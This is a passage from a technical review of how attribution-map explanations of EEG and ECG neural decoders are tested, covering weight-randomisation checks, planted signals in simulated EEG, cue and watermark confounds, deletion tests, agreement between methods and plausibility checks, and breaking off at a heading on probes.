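When an attribution map highlights the back of someone's head, nobody can check whether it is right, because nobody knows what the decoder relied on. Some researchers therefore plant a signal at a known place and time, train a network to detect it and see whether the map highlights it. Others deliberately damage a network and see whether the map changes. These experiments deserve more weight than an expert's opinion that a map makes sense, because a map can clearly fail them. They can also show how attribution methods behave on trained networks, which the theorems in the previous section leave open.

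A planted signal is still an imperfect standard for judging a map, because it shows where the useful information was, not which information the network used. If a network recognises a two-second burst from its first half-second, a map faithful to the network will cover only that half-second and score lower for omitting the rest.

### Scrambling the network

The oldest of these tests needs no planted signal. Replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers erases everything it learned, so a map that explains its output should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomising the weights layer by layer from the output down. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them. It got more than 95% of the training images right but could only guess on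 new ones. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the layers, failed. Its maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a network.

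After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps of a photographed bird still showed its outline. Both methods multiply by the input, so its shape appears in the map whatever the network does. The signs of the contributions did change, and with signs included, the rank correlation between old and new maps fell to zero almost immediately. A clinician looking only at the outline might not notice that the network was broken.

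Passing shows only that a method's maps depend on the network, not that they are right. Failing is not quite conclusive either, because the result depends on the images and the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed this. If a picture contains a single object, even a random network's map may highlight it. The researchers therefore made pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures because its maps highlighted whichever object determined the label.

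In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) used the test on medical signals. They applied 12 methods to networks that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and randomised one network, which detected atrial fibrillation. For most methods, the correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation fell to nearly zero. It fell more slowly, and never quite to zero, for the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

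They also trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, changing only the random starting weights, and compared the ten networks' maps of the same heartbeats. The average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods. SmoothGrad had the highest, at 0.82, but that doesn't make it the best method, since maps that depend less on the weights will agree more across networks. Two equally accurate networks may really use different parts of a heartbeat, so low agreement doesn't prove that a method has failed. It does mean that a maker who retrains a decoder should expect the explanation of an old recording to change.

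### Signals planted in simulated EEG

The most direct test for neural decoders comes from Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, who built artificial EEG with a simulation toolbox called SEREEGA. It places signals at chosen points in a model of the brain and calculates how they would spread through the head to the scalp. Each trial was one second long, with 62 channels and 250 samples per channel. The researchers set three tasks:

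- **Timing.** Four classes of brief responses differed in when they occurred, whether they were positive or negative, or which part of the brain they came from. Each class had 10,000 trials.
- **Rhythm.** Four classes contained a burst of activity in different frequency bands, from 3–8 to 30–58 cycles per second.
- **Location.** Two classes contained signals from the left or right half of the brain.

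They added noise at five levels. The signal had a little under half the power of the noise at the mildest level and about a two-hundredth at the harshest. On the timing task, where guessing would give 25%, a convolutional network classified 99.5% of trials correctly at the mildest level and 73.7% at the harshest. On the rhythm task, its accuracy fell from 98% to 42%.

For the timing and rhythm tasks, the researchers scored each map by the share of its attribution that fell within the planted signal:

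score = attribution inside the planted signal / total attribution

To test location, they compared the map with the true scalp pattern, because the signal from a source in the brain reaches every electrode to some extent. They then randomised the weights and, separately, the labels, as Adebayo and colleagues had done. The table gives the results for eight of the twelve methods.

| Method | Timing | Rhythm | Location | Maps depend on the trained network? |
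|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, LRP, gradient times input | Best | Best | Good | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Poor | Best, except in heavy noise | Yes |
| Plain gradient | Good | Good | Good | Too little |
| Guided backpropagation | Good | Good | Poor | Too little |
| ScoreCAM | Poor | Poor | Best | Too little |
| Grad-CAM++ | Worst | Among the worst | Good | Too little |

The other four were deconvolution, FullGrad, LayerCAM and Guided Grad-CAM. The first three also produced maps that stayed too similar after randomisation, and Guided Grad-CAM did poorly at pointing to the right place. The plain gradient result matters most in practice because the researchers' literature search found that it was the most common method in EEG studies. Its maps often pointed to the right place, but a network that had learned nothing produced similar maps.

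The plain gradient had passed when tested on images, but it failed here and did badly in the ECG study. Both later teams used Captum, a software package that drops the gradient's sign by default. This may explain part of the difference, since the signs mattered so much in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments.

DeepLIFT came first on timing and rhythm, with LRP and gradient times input close behind. These aren't three independent successes, because LRP closely matches gradient times input on networks like this one. Adebayo and colleagues note that DeepLIFT also gives the same result if the baseline is zero and the layers have no constant terms. The experiment used a baseline of zero, so the three methods may have been largely equivalent here.

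The accuracy threshold was also easier to reach on the rhythm task. The researchers counted a method as accurate if its average score was above 0.55. A map that spread its attribution evenly across the trial would score about 0.1 on a brief response, which lasted a tenth of a second and filled a tenth of the trial, but about 0.5 on the rhythm bursts, which lasted 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. The score also measured only whether the map covered the burst, not whether anyone could tell from it which frequency the network had detected. The study is therefore good evidence that DeepLIFT can show when something happened, but much weaker evidence that it can show which rhythm mattered.

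Other researchers have used results like these to choose a method. *Response coupling with an auxiliary neural signal for enhancing brain signal detection* explains EEGNet's output with DeepLIFT and a version of LRP because earlier work had shown these two to perform best for EEG. This is a sensible way to choose, but the ranking may not hold for EEGNet, which merges the electrodes near its input, whereas the network in the simulation merged them only after its temporal layers.

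### An arrow on the screen

Simulated EEG has none of the confounds of a real experiment. Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues (2026) studied one such confound in *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*. In experiments on imagined movement, an arrow on a screen usually indicates which hand the participant should imagine moving. The brain responds to the arrow itself within a fraction of a second, and its response can differ between left and right arrows. A decoder could therefore get the right answer by detecting which arrow the person saw.

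The researchers used recordings of 85 people from one public data set (Dreyer2023) and 54 from another (Lee2019). They cut two windows of equal length from every trial, one starting when the arrow appeared and the other half a second later, by which time they expected the response to the arrow to be over. They trained DeepConvNet, a convolutional network with about 283,000 parameters, and REVE, a foundation model with 69 million, on each set of windows. For comparison they used common spatial patterns with a linear classifier, the standard hand-designed method. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each decoder gained or lost when the window included the arrow's appearance.

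| Decoder | Dreyer2023 | Lee2019 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConvNet, tested on a new person | +12.6 | +5.4 |
| REVE, tested on a new person | +8.9 | +5.3 |
| Hand-designed, tested on a new person | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| Hand-designed, trained and tested on the same person | −0.1 | −2.6 |

These gains would be useless to a person with paralysis, who has no arrow showing them what to do. In stroke rehabilitation, patients may still see an arrow, and the device could reward them for attending to the screen rather than for activating the motor cortex.

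The hand-designed method avoided the problem partly because the researchers filtered its data more narrowly. They kept only rhythms between 8 and 30 cycles per second, which removes most of the slow response to the arrow. The deep networks received everything from 0.5 to 40 cycles per second. The hand-designed method also averages power over the whole window, so it can't isolate a brief event. The comparison doesn't show how a deep network would behave with the narrower filter.

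Trocellier and colleagues then computed plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT for both deep models, and the three methods gave similar maps. For DeepConvNet on Dreyer2023, attribution peaked 0.19 seconds after the arrow appeared. Two electrodes towards the back of the head, P3 and P4, received 18.2% and 12.0% of the total, whereas an equal split among all 27 electrodes would have given each 3.7%. When the window began later, the attribution spread over the whole trial, and C3 and C4, over the motor cortex, received the most. The maps for Lee2019 changed in broadly the same way, but less clearly.

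Removing the electrodes highlighted at the back of the scalp map left most of the bias in place. When the researchers ran DeepConvNet without P3, P4 and Pz, the electrode between them, including the arrow still raised accuracy from 75.1% to 84.3%, probably because the visual response spreads to the other electrodes. The map of time was more useful because it pointed to the first half-second, and moving the window was the only remedy that worked.

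REVE's maps also had peaks about one second apart with all three attribution methods. The researchers suggest that the peaks appear because REVE cuts the recording into one-second pieces. If so, all three methods highlighted a pattern that came from the model's design rather than from the brain.

### Discovery or confirmation

Trocellier and colleagues suspected the effect of the arrow from the start and chose their two windows to test it, so attribution did not discover it. They cite an earlier experiment in which a linear decoder had distinguished left from right cues by the visual response alone, with 88.75% accuracy when the cue appeared on one side of the screen. Comparing the accuracies then revealed the bias without any map. The researchers also averaged the raw EEG around the moment the arrow appeared and found a visual response that differed between the classes, and differed more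 in the people whose accuracy had changed most. This analysis doesn't use the network, and it supports the researchers' account at least as well as the maps do.

The maps could still have prompted someone to investigate, since an analyst who expected a sustained rhythm over the motor cortex would probably wonder about a spike at 0.19 seconds near the back of the head. But to establish that maps reveal unsuspected confounds, researchers would also have to show that the maps do not highlight a suspicious signal that is present in the data but that the network has not learned to use.

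Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran that control on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained three kinds of network. For the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a confound. For the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was useless as a clue. The third was trained on pictures without it. The first kind used the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.92 on similar pictures but 0.79 when the watermark was unrelated to the animal.

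Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases, giving its pixels roughly twice the average importance. Whether the picture contained a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a confound or a useless addition during training explained 2% or 3%. The methods gave the watermark the most importance in networks trained without watermarks.

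The researchers measured each picture separately, and these results are the most relevant to a disputed prediction. For four of the five methods, the spread of scores for networks that relied on the watermark was hard to distinguish by eye from the spread for networks trained with a useless watermark, so nobody could have told from one picture's map which kind of network had produced it.

In a well-known story, LRP revealed that an image classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues point out that the method would probably have highlighted the watermark anyway. The discovery depended on a further check, which showed that the watermark appeared mainly on pictures of horses.

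The experiment is strong evidence against reading a highlighted region as something the network has learned to rely on, but there are two reasonable objections. First, a watermark can affect a network that never learned to use it. The third kind of network scored slightly lower on watermarked pictures, so a map that highlights the watermark may be faithful. Second, Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the contributions. In a network that relies on the watermark, its pixels should consistently count as evidence for "dog", and a signed map might have shown this. The experiment also used only one type of network and no EEG.

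The study of the arrow lacks this control. The maps that peaked early came from recordings containing a visual response that the maps could highlight. The other recordings began too late to include it. The researchers could have taken the network trained on the later window and mapped its output on recordings that included the arrow. If those maps had also peaked at 0.19 seconds, the peak would have reflected the recording more than the decoder. Without that test, the accuracy figures are better evidence of the bias than the maps are.

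### Noise that helps the decoder

Haufe's group has also planted suppressors in test data, like the noise channel in the previous section. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which tested linear models, many popular methods performed poorly. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extended the test to nonlinear problems, with small block shapes hidden in different kinds of background noise.

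Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, used the same benchmark to test a remedy called PatternLocal. It extends the activation patterns described in the previous section to single predictions of a nonlinear model. The method first fits a simple linear model with weights w around the trial, as LIME does. It then takes training examples similar to the trial and calculates

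a = Cov(x, wᵀx) / Var(wᵀx)

so that each channel's value depends on how closely the channel varies with the linear model's output. One of their examples has three channels, two signals s₁ and s₂, and noise d:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The class depends on whether the two signals have the same sign, and the best decoder calculates (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. For a trial with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the gradient is (1, 2, 1). The third channel contains only noise but gets the same value as the first. PatternLocal gives values in the proportions 1, 2 and 0. A clinician would want to see this result, but as with an activation pattern, the zero doesn't mean that the decoder ignores the third channel.

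The method gives the noise channel a value of zero only if it includes a wide enough range of training examples. If it counts only examples almost identical to the trial, the correlations between channels that expose the noise disappear, and the method gives the same result as the gradient. In the researchers' simulation, the noise channel's value was almost zero.

On the nonlinear tasks, PatternLocal generally beat the other attribution methods. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, simple edge detectors did as well or better. The researchers also tuned each method's settings against the known answers, which the maker of a seizure detector can't do with real recordings. PatternLocal also needs training examples that line up. EEG trials that all start with the same stimulus might meet this condition, but seizures that can begin at any moment probably wouldn't.

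### From the average to one trial

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) planted much simpler signals. Each series had 150 time points of random noise, with one pattern (a step, pulse, wave or ramp) added at a random position. The two classes differed only in the pattern's height or length. The researchers scored maps from three methods (the plain gradient, integrated gradients and occlusion) on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

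An accurate network did not guarantee a good map. One network distinguished long ramps from short ones with 92.7% accuracy, yet the average scores of its maps ranged from −0.02 to 0.13. The highest average in the study, 0.75, came from a network with only 72% accuracy. Some scores may be low because the researchers expected maps to cover the whole of a step, even though a network can recognise a step from its edges alone.

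In seven of the eight data sets, the maps also located the taller or longer pattern better than the shorter one. With one network, occlusion scored 0.68 for tall waves and 0.31 for short ones. An average over both classes would hide this difference. A seizure detector's maps might be good for "seizure" and poor for "no seizure", which is the output a patient is more likely to dispute after a missed seizure.

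Baer and colleagues also checked whether a deletion test could identify the individual series whose maps were right. Within each data set and class, the correlation between a map's deletion score and its score against the known explanation was between −0.18 and 0.29. So a maker who doesn't know the right explanation can't rely on a good deletion score to show that the map of a particular trial points to the right place.

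The two EEG studies aren't much help with single trials, because Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal report average scores, and Trocellier and colleagues averaged their maps over trials and people. An average score of 0.8 could mean that every map puts 80% of its attribution in the right place, or that eight maps in ten are perfect and the other two put all of theirs in the wrong place. The suspended train driver needs to know which is true and, if it is the second, whether the map of their own recording is one of the wrong ones.

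Simulated EEG is also much simpler than real EEG. It usually contains one informative signal per trial, without blinks, tense muscles or loose electrodes, so a network trained on it has little else to learn. Makers could test under conditions closer to those of their own product by adding artificial signals to real recordings and reporting how many individual maps highlight them. This is becoming easier because research teams no longer have to program the whole procedure themselves. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes free software that generates the signals, records where they are and scores the maps.

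Explanations of wrong predictions are harder to test. If a network misses a planted signal and chooses the wrong class, the experimenter no longer knows what the map should highlight, because something in the noise may have caused the error. Yet people mostly ask for explanations when they think the decoder was wrong. With planted confounds, the experimenter can come closer to knowing the right explanation for an error. If a network that relies on watermarks labels a watermarked picture of a cat as a dog, the experimenter can remove the watermark and run the network again. If the answer changes to "cat", the watermark made the difference, and a good map of that error should highlight it.

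## Explanations of decoders on real recordings

A real recording contains no planted signal, so nobody knows in advance what a good map should highlight. Researchers use three substitutes: deletion tests, comparisons between the maps that different methods produce for the same decoder, and checks of whether a map fits what neuroscientists already know about the brain. Each of the three can pass a misleading map or fail a faithful one.

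### Deletion tests

To run a deletion test, a researcher sorts the inputs by attribution, replaces them one after another from the top of the list and runs the decoder after each step. If F(k) is the output after k replacements, the average fall is

(1/K) Σ [F(0) − F(k)], with the sum running from k = 1 to K

Suppose a drowsiness decoder's output starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as the three channels the map ranks highest are removed one by one. The drops from the starting output are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, which average about 0.57. If removing channels in random order gives an average drop of 0.2, the map is better than chance at finding channels that affect the output.

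In 2023, Cui and colleagues published what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of attribution methods across EEG models and data sets. They applied seven methods to two small convolutional networks, EEGNet and InterpretableCNN. The test data were 900 trials of imagined movement from nine people, 1,000 trials from ten people who had just seen a spelling device guess right or wrong, and 1,100 trials from eleven people in a driving simulator. Besides the deletion test, they ran a sensitivity test, in which they set 100 random patches of each trial to zero, one at a time, and correlated the change in the score with the attribution inside the patch.

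Gradient times input, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and LRP did much better than random maps. Removing less than a tenth of the data in the order these four methods gave brought the average probability of the predicted class below 0.2. Their median correlations in the sensitivity test were between 0.4 and 1. The plain gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation mostly did no better than random maps.

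However, the tests favoured the methods that did best, because both tests set inputs to zero. For a linear decoder, gradient times input is exactly how much the score falls when an input is set to zero. The plain gradient instead describes the effect of a small change. Its poor result shows that it can't predict the effect of deletions, but it may still describe the network correctly.

Single-trial results are more useful for a disputed prediction. Even with the four better methods, explanation quality varied a good deal. With the longest patches, correlations for imagined movement ranged from about 0.6 to 1 for EEGNet but from 0.2 to 0.8 for InterpretableCNN. For drowsiness, they stayed between 0.8 and 1.

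In one case, InterpretableCNN made a wrong prediction with a probability of 0.6, and the map showed CP3, an electrode towards the back of the head on the left, as the strongest support for it. When the researchers set CP3 to zero, the probability rose to 0.98 instead of falling. A map for EEGNet looked similar but did much better when tested, and nobody could have told which map was better by looking at them. Removing the 7% of the data highlighted in the EEGNet map lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.

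Cui and colleagues therefore recommend publishing test results with every map. Their own examples omit the effect of removing the same amount of data at random, which a reader would need for comparison. In a drowsiness example, removing the highlighted 28% of the recording lowered the probability from 1.0 to 0.28, but removing any 28% might have disrupted the network's output. An example from the spelling task is more convincing, because removing only 2% of the data lowered the probability from 0.96 to 0.33.

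### Why a good deletion score can mislead

Setting part of a recording to zero leaves abrupt steps in the signal that may not have occurred in the training data. The network's output may then fall because the input is unusual rather than because the missing part was important. Comparing the result with random deletion only partly solves this, because explanation methods that multiply by the input tend to select the tallest waves, and removing those distorts a recording more than removing random points does. A harder test would compare removing the parts the explanation map ranks highest with removing the tallest waves, chosen without using the network.

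Beating random deletion is therefore a modest achievement. *Cortical-SSM* (2025) describes a decoder of imagined movement whose maps beat random deletion on 100 samples from two public data sets (p < 0.001). The maps also passed an insertion test, which adds the highest-ranked inputs first and measures how fast the output rises. These results are unlikely to be luck, but the p-value doesn't show that the maps are much better than random ones.

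In *An Explainable Self‐Supervised Temporal Transformer for Participant‐Level Classification of Depressive Symptoms*, removing the five highest-ranked channels lowered the probability of elevated symptoms by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.06 for five random channels. This average covers only people the decoder had classified correctly, and it doesn't show whether the explanation map was right for any one of them. Maps from two recording runs had a rank correlation of 0.63, so the explanation changed somewhat between recordings.

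### Deletion tests on foundation models

Ma and Wang applied six attribution methods to five EEG foundation models. They used recordings from 64 people with and without depression, a hospital collection (TUAB) of 2,993 normal and abnormal sessions, and a collection of short events such as epileptic discharges. In their main test, they replaced one channel at a time with its average value and measured the mean fall in the output. They calculated the rank correlation between these falls and the mean attributions, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly. The table shows the results on TUAB for two of the methods.

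| Model | Integrated gradients, normal | Integrated gradients, abnormal | Occlusion, normal | Occlusion, abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| EEGMamba | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| LaBraM | −0.15 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| EEGPT | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| BIOT | −0.35 | 0.09 | −0.41 | 0.76 |

Integrated gradients matched the test result almost perfectly for one class of one model but had no reliable relation to it for BIOT. Occlusion scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons, but it had an unfair advantage because it works by hiding parts of the input, so the test mostly repeats its calculation. Its −0.41 for BIOT is therefore surprising. Deletion scores depend on how the researcher deletes the input, so the replacement values may have differed, or hiding short segments may affect BIOT differently from hiding a whole channel.

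A poor decoder still responds to some inputs more than others, and a faithful attribution map would show which ones, even if they were meaningless. Ma and Wang's explanation of the low scores for LaBraM and BIOT therefore doesn't follow. They suggest that these models may have performed worse on the task, and that attributions can be faithful only if a model has learned meaningful patterns.

These scores describe averages over confident, correct predictions (those with a probability of at least 0.7), although the TUAB table names one subject for each class, so it may rest on just two people. Averaging before comparing can hide serious errors, as an invented example with two channels shows:

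| | Fall when A is hidden | Fall when B is hidden | Attribution to A | Attribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Trial 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The map ranks the channels wrongly in both trials, yet the averages agree perfectly.

Results for timing were weaker. On one type of epileptic discharge, SHAP's ranking of EEGMamba's five time segments matched the deletion results perfectly, while LIME's and occlusion's rankings were negatively correlated with them. The perfect match could be luck, because five segments have only 120 possible orders and the three models that used five segments gave 18 comparisons. If those comparisons were independent, at least one would match perfectly by chance about one time in seven.

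### When methods agree

Many researchers take agreement between methods as a sign that an explanation is reliable. A common measure is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of channels:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026) compares five methods of explaining a depression decoder. The study used existing 19-channel recordings of 70 patients with moderate to severe depression and 70 healthy people, and cut the first five minutes of each recording into two-second windows. The decoder, a convolutional network called InceptionTime, classified 91% of the people correctly.

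Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM had a τ of 0.93, meaning they ordered about 6 of the 171 channel pairs differently. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by running DeepLIFT with many baselines, had a τ of only 0.36 to 0.44 with the other methods, or about 50 pairs in opposite order. DeepSHAP gave T4, an electrode over the right temple, high values for both patients and healthy people, whereas integrated gradients separated the two groups more sharply. The methods shared several of their highest-ranked electrodes, so much of the disagreement is probably about lower-ranked ones.

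The agreement of 0.93 is weaker evidence than it seems. Grad-CAM can't distinguish electrodes well, so the researchers supplemented it with gradient times input, a close relative of integrated gradients. If the channel ranking came from that supplement, the comparison was between two nearly identical calculations. The agreement of 0.89 between integrated gradients and permutation is better evidence that the shared ranking reflects the network, because permutation shuffles a channel's values and doesn't use gradients.

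DeepSHAP's different results may come from its baselines rather than from its use of Shapley values. It used 40 random windows from the training data as baselines, while integrated gradients used zeros, and changing the baseline can completely change an attribution even for a linear decoder. In *E-MDD*, another framework for recognising depression from EEG, DeepSHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with both integrated gradients and occlusion. But the methods ranked 512 internal numbers of the foundation model EEGPT instead of electrodes. If the remaining steps from those numbers to the output are almost linear, the methods should agree, and a neurologist cannot learn from their agreement where on the scalp the evidence came from.

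Methods can also share a flaw, as suggested by the one-second peaks that Trocellier and colleagues found in all three kinds of map for REVE. Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, since they may measure different things.

Šarčević and Frid removed the signs of the attributions, then compared only averages over windows, people and training runs. Their methods could therefore agree that an electrode mattered but disagree about whether it was evidence for or against depression. *EEGDecoder-x*, a study of Alzheimer's and Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, found that gradients and occlusion highlighted different regions in individual trials. It then reported the whole distribution of agreement across trials, which is better because readers can see how many trials have conflicting explanations.

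### When a map fits the textbook

Plausibility checks are the most common of the three substitutes and the easiest to pass. Arends and colleagues note that researchers who explain heart recordings rarely evaluate their maps beyond a few illustrative examples, and that trust in maps that "look right" is increasingly in doubt.

Studies of depression show that agreement with earlier research is a weak check on a decoder's explanations. Šarčević and Frid's combined ranking put T6, O2, F4, Fz and T4 first, mostly on the right side of the head. Ma and Wang applied integrated gradients to CBraMod, and the leading electrodes for depressed people were C4, F3, F8, C3 and F4, over the front and centre. The transformer study found Fz, FCz, Cz, CPz and Pz, all on the midline. The decoders and data differed, so all three maps could be faithful. But Šarčević and Frid found earlier research that fitted their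 result, and Ma and Wang found earlier research that fitted theirs, so comparing a map with the literature can't rule out many wrong explanations. Šarčević and Frid also point out that no definitive EEG marker of depression exists.

A plausible electrode map can also fail to reveal a confound. In Šarčević and Frid's data, the men with depression were 45 years old on average, and the healthy men were 36. EEG changes with age, so the network may have learned partly to recognise older men.

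The check is stricter if researchers define a match beforehand. For abnormal recordings, Ma and Wang listed eight electrodes around the temples as clinically relevant. Half of TUAB's 16 electrode pairs include at least one of them, so five pairs drawn at random would usually contain two or three matches. CBraMod's top five pairs all matched, which would happen by chance about once in 78 draws. With integrated gradients, EEGMamba and BIOT had two matches each, no better than chance.

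### Sleep stages

Expectations are clearer in sleep medicine, because its scoring rules associate each sleep stage with particular rhythms. Sandhu and colleagues used these rules to measure plausibility. For each 30 seconds of recording, they calculated the rank correlation, across 3,000 time points, between the attribution and the strength of the expected rhythm, such as slow waves in deep sleep. They tested five methods on one EEG channel from 20 healthy adults and from 100 sleep-clinic patients, grouped by the severity of their sleep apnoea.

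Integrated gradients had the highest average in both data sets, but its best result for any sleep stage was only 0.31. The order of the other methods is less settled than the paper suggests. In its results for healthy sleepers, DeepLIFT scored higher than SHAP in four of the five stages, although the paper ranks SHAP higher in all settings.

The researchers acknowledge a more basic problem, which is that three of the methods, including integrated gradients, multiply by the input. These methods therefore tend to give high values where waves are tall, which is where the reference measure is also high. The figures suggest that this matters, because the correlation for deep sleep was no lower where the decoder performed badly. It was 0.29 in healthy adults, where the decoder scored 87 out of 100 on a measure that counts both misses and false detections, and 0.31 in the patients with the mildest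 breathing problems, where it scored 33. If the correlation showed that the network had learned to recognise slow waves, it should probably have been lower in those patients.

The researchers also defend explaining only the network that reads the EEG (the encoder) and not the later step that picks the final sleep stages. They reason that only the encoder learns features from the EEG, that the later step receives only the encoder's scores, and that no standard method exists for explaining that step. This is sensible for studying the encoder, but it leaves out something important for explaining a sleep report, because the later step can change results a great deal. In patients with severe apnoea, the score for REM sleep was 57 with this step and 33 with a simpler one in its place.

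Sandhu and colleagues calculated a correlation for each stretch of recording but reported only averages. The maps they published are from the correctly classified stretches with the highest correlations, so a typical map looks less convincing. They did not test whether the maps highlighted artefacts.

### From electrodes to rhythms and regions

Neurologists describe seizures by their rhythm and where they begin, and *EEG-PRISM* converts attributions into those terms. The researchers checked the conversion on simulated signals, then applied it to five networks that detect seizures in two-second windows of recordings from 124 people. The networks classified about 87% of windows correctly. Attribution was highest for rhythms of roughly 1 to 8 cycles per second, which clinicians also mentioned most often in their reports.

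The researchers then compared the brain region with the most attribution during the first 30 seconds of each seizure with the region where clinicians thought it had begun. The two matched about half the time. Random guessing among the five regions would be correct 20% of the time, but always naming the right posterior region is a stronger baseline. It would be correct for 36% of people, because seizures began there in 45 of the 124. The conversion also multiplies by the strength of each source, so it would be useful to know how often the strongest source alone gives the correct region.

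A mismatch wouldn't prove that the map was wrong, either. The networks only had to detect seizures, which they could do from activity that had already spread to the other side of the brain. Even a correct map might therefore not show a surgeon where the seizure began.

In a second application, the researchers averaged maps for people with and without autism and found that the two groups' maps differed in slow rhythms and in the temporal lobes. The best network classified 66% of the 177 people correctly, and the researchers analysed only the maps from those people. A network that could classify only a third of the people and guessed at random for the rest would do equally well, and half of its correct answers would be luck. The researchers used recordings free of obvious artefacts but didn't test whether the network relied on any that remained. This matters because eye movements also produce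 slow signals at the front of the head, where both groups' maps were strongest.

### Eyes, muscles and loose electrodes

In several studies, the explanations pointed to signals from outside the brain. Cui and colleagues show maps that highlight a faulty sensor, muscle tension and blinks. The drowsiness decoder used muscle noise as evidence that a driver was alert, and many recordings with such noise came from alert drivers. In the spelling task, blinks counted as evidence that the device's guess was correct, perhaps because people relaxed and blinked after a correct guess.

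Whether relying on blinks is a fault in a decoder depends on the product. Blinking is a real sign of alertness, and removing it from the data lowered the drowsiness decoder's accuracy by about 30 percentage points for one person. A company may reasonably sell a headband that detects blinks, as long as it doesn't claim that the headband measures only brain activity.

In *Explainable AI Insights Into EEG Classification and Its Alignment to Neural Correlates*, Eilts, Ivucic and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that networks share across people. Their main data came from 16 people who listened to one of two stories played at the same time, one on the left and one on the right. They trained a separate EEGNet for each person on everyone else's recordings, and the networks averaged 71% accuracy. They then used concept relevance propagation, an extension of LRP that follows the share of the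 output passing through one chosen filter. For each of the 16 filters in the last convolutional layer, they picked the few trials with the highest relevance and grouped filters that responded to them in similar ways.

For each side, the filters formed two groups, and every network contributed to both. The researchers also split the recordings into independent components and used software to label each one as brain, eye, muscle or noise. In every group, an eye component was among the most relevant. People apparently tended to look towards the story they were following, and the experiment did not control where they looked. Strong relevance at the back of the head, over the brain areas that process vision, fits this explanation.

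Eilts and colleagues conclude that the networks don't depend on idiosyncratic artefacts. That conclusion doesn't exclude the eye signal, which came from a habit the listeners shared. Finding the same pattern in many people rules out a quirk of one recording but not a confound that affects everyone. A hearing aid that relied on the eye signal to follow attention might work well until its wearer listened to one person while looking at another.

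### Findings that recur across studies

The most broadly supported finding is that EEG decoders often use signals from outside the brain, or brain responses unrelated to the intended task. Studies of imagined movement, drowsiness, spelling and listening have found this with different networks and methods. In the most convincing cases, researchers confirmed it without relying on the explanation map, for example by removing blinks, blanking out electrodes or starting the recording after an arrow had appeared. Researchers can use maps to decide which of these checks to run.

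The evidence for particular methods is more limited. DeepLIFT, LRP and gradient times input did well on small convolutional networks, with both real recordings and simulated EEG. No method was reliably best on foundation models, so a maker can't assume that a method chosen from the literature will work on a new decoder.

Maps of location also seem more consistent than maps of timing, at least in recordings without a fixed starting event. Ma and Wang found this with deletion tests, and Šarčević and Frid set aside their maps of timing because the patterns varied across people and training runs. The arrow experiment was an exception, probably because everyone's brain responded to the arrow at nearly the same moment.

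There is little evidence about single trials, and most of it is discouraging. Cui and colleagues found large differences in quality between trials, and Eilts and colleagues advise drawing conclusions from aggregated maps because individual patterns vary so much. Most of the evidence also comes from correct predictions. Ma and Wang, the EEG-PRISM researchers and the transformer study all left errors out of their main tests, but a patient whose seizure went undetected would need an explanation of an error. In one of the few published tests on a wrong prediction, Cui and colleagues removed CP3 and the map failed. A maker could run the same test on a disputed recording in a few seconds and at least withhold a map that fails it.

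## Probes and interventions inside the decoder

In a deletion test, researchers change the recording and watch the output. Anyone who has the network itself can also study the numbers it computes between the recording and the output. A probe reads a property, such as the person's age, from those numbers. An intervention changes some of them and measures the effect on the output. Of these two methods, only an intervention can show that a prediction depended on a property, and only if researchers have correctly identified what they changed.

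These methods are common in research on language models but new to brain decoding. In a short research proposal, *Building Interpretable, Trust-worthy Systems for Neural Signal Decoding*, Xu (2026) observed that computational neuroscientists rarely applied them. Xu planned to use several on decoders, have neuroscientists rate the explanations for clarity and biological plausibility, and test new hypotheses in the laboratory, but had no results yet. Neither the ratings nor the laboratory tests would show whether an explanation matches what the decoder computed.

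By September 2026, researchers had tried such methods on several EEG foundation models and a speech decoder. No published study seems to have applied them to implants that record individual neurons in people, and the closest was done in mice.

### Reading a property with a probe

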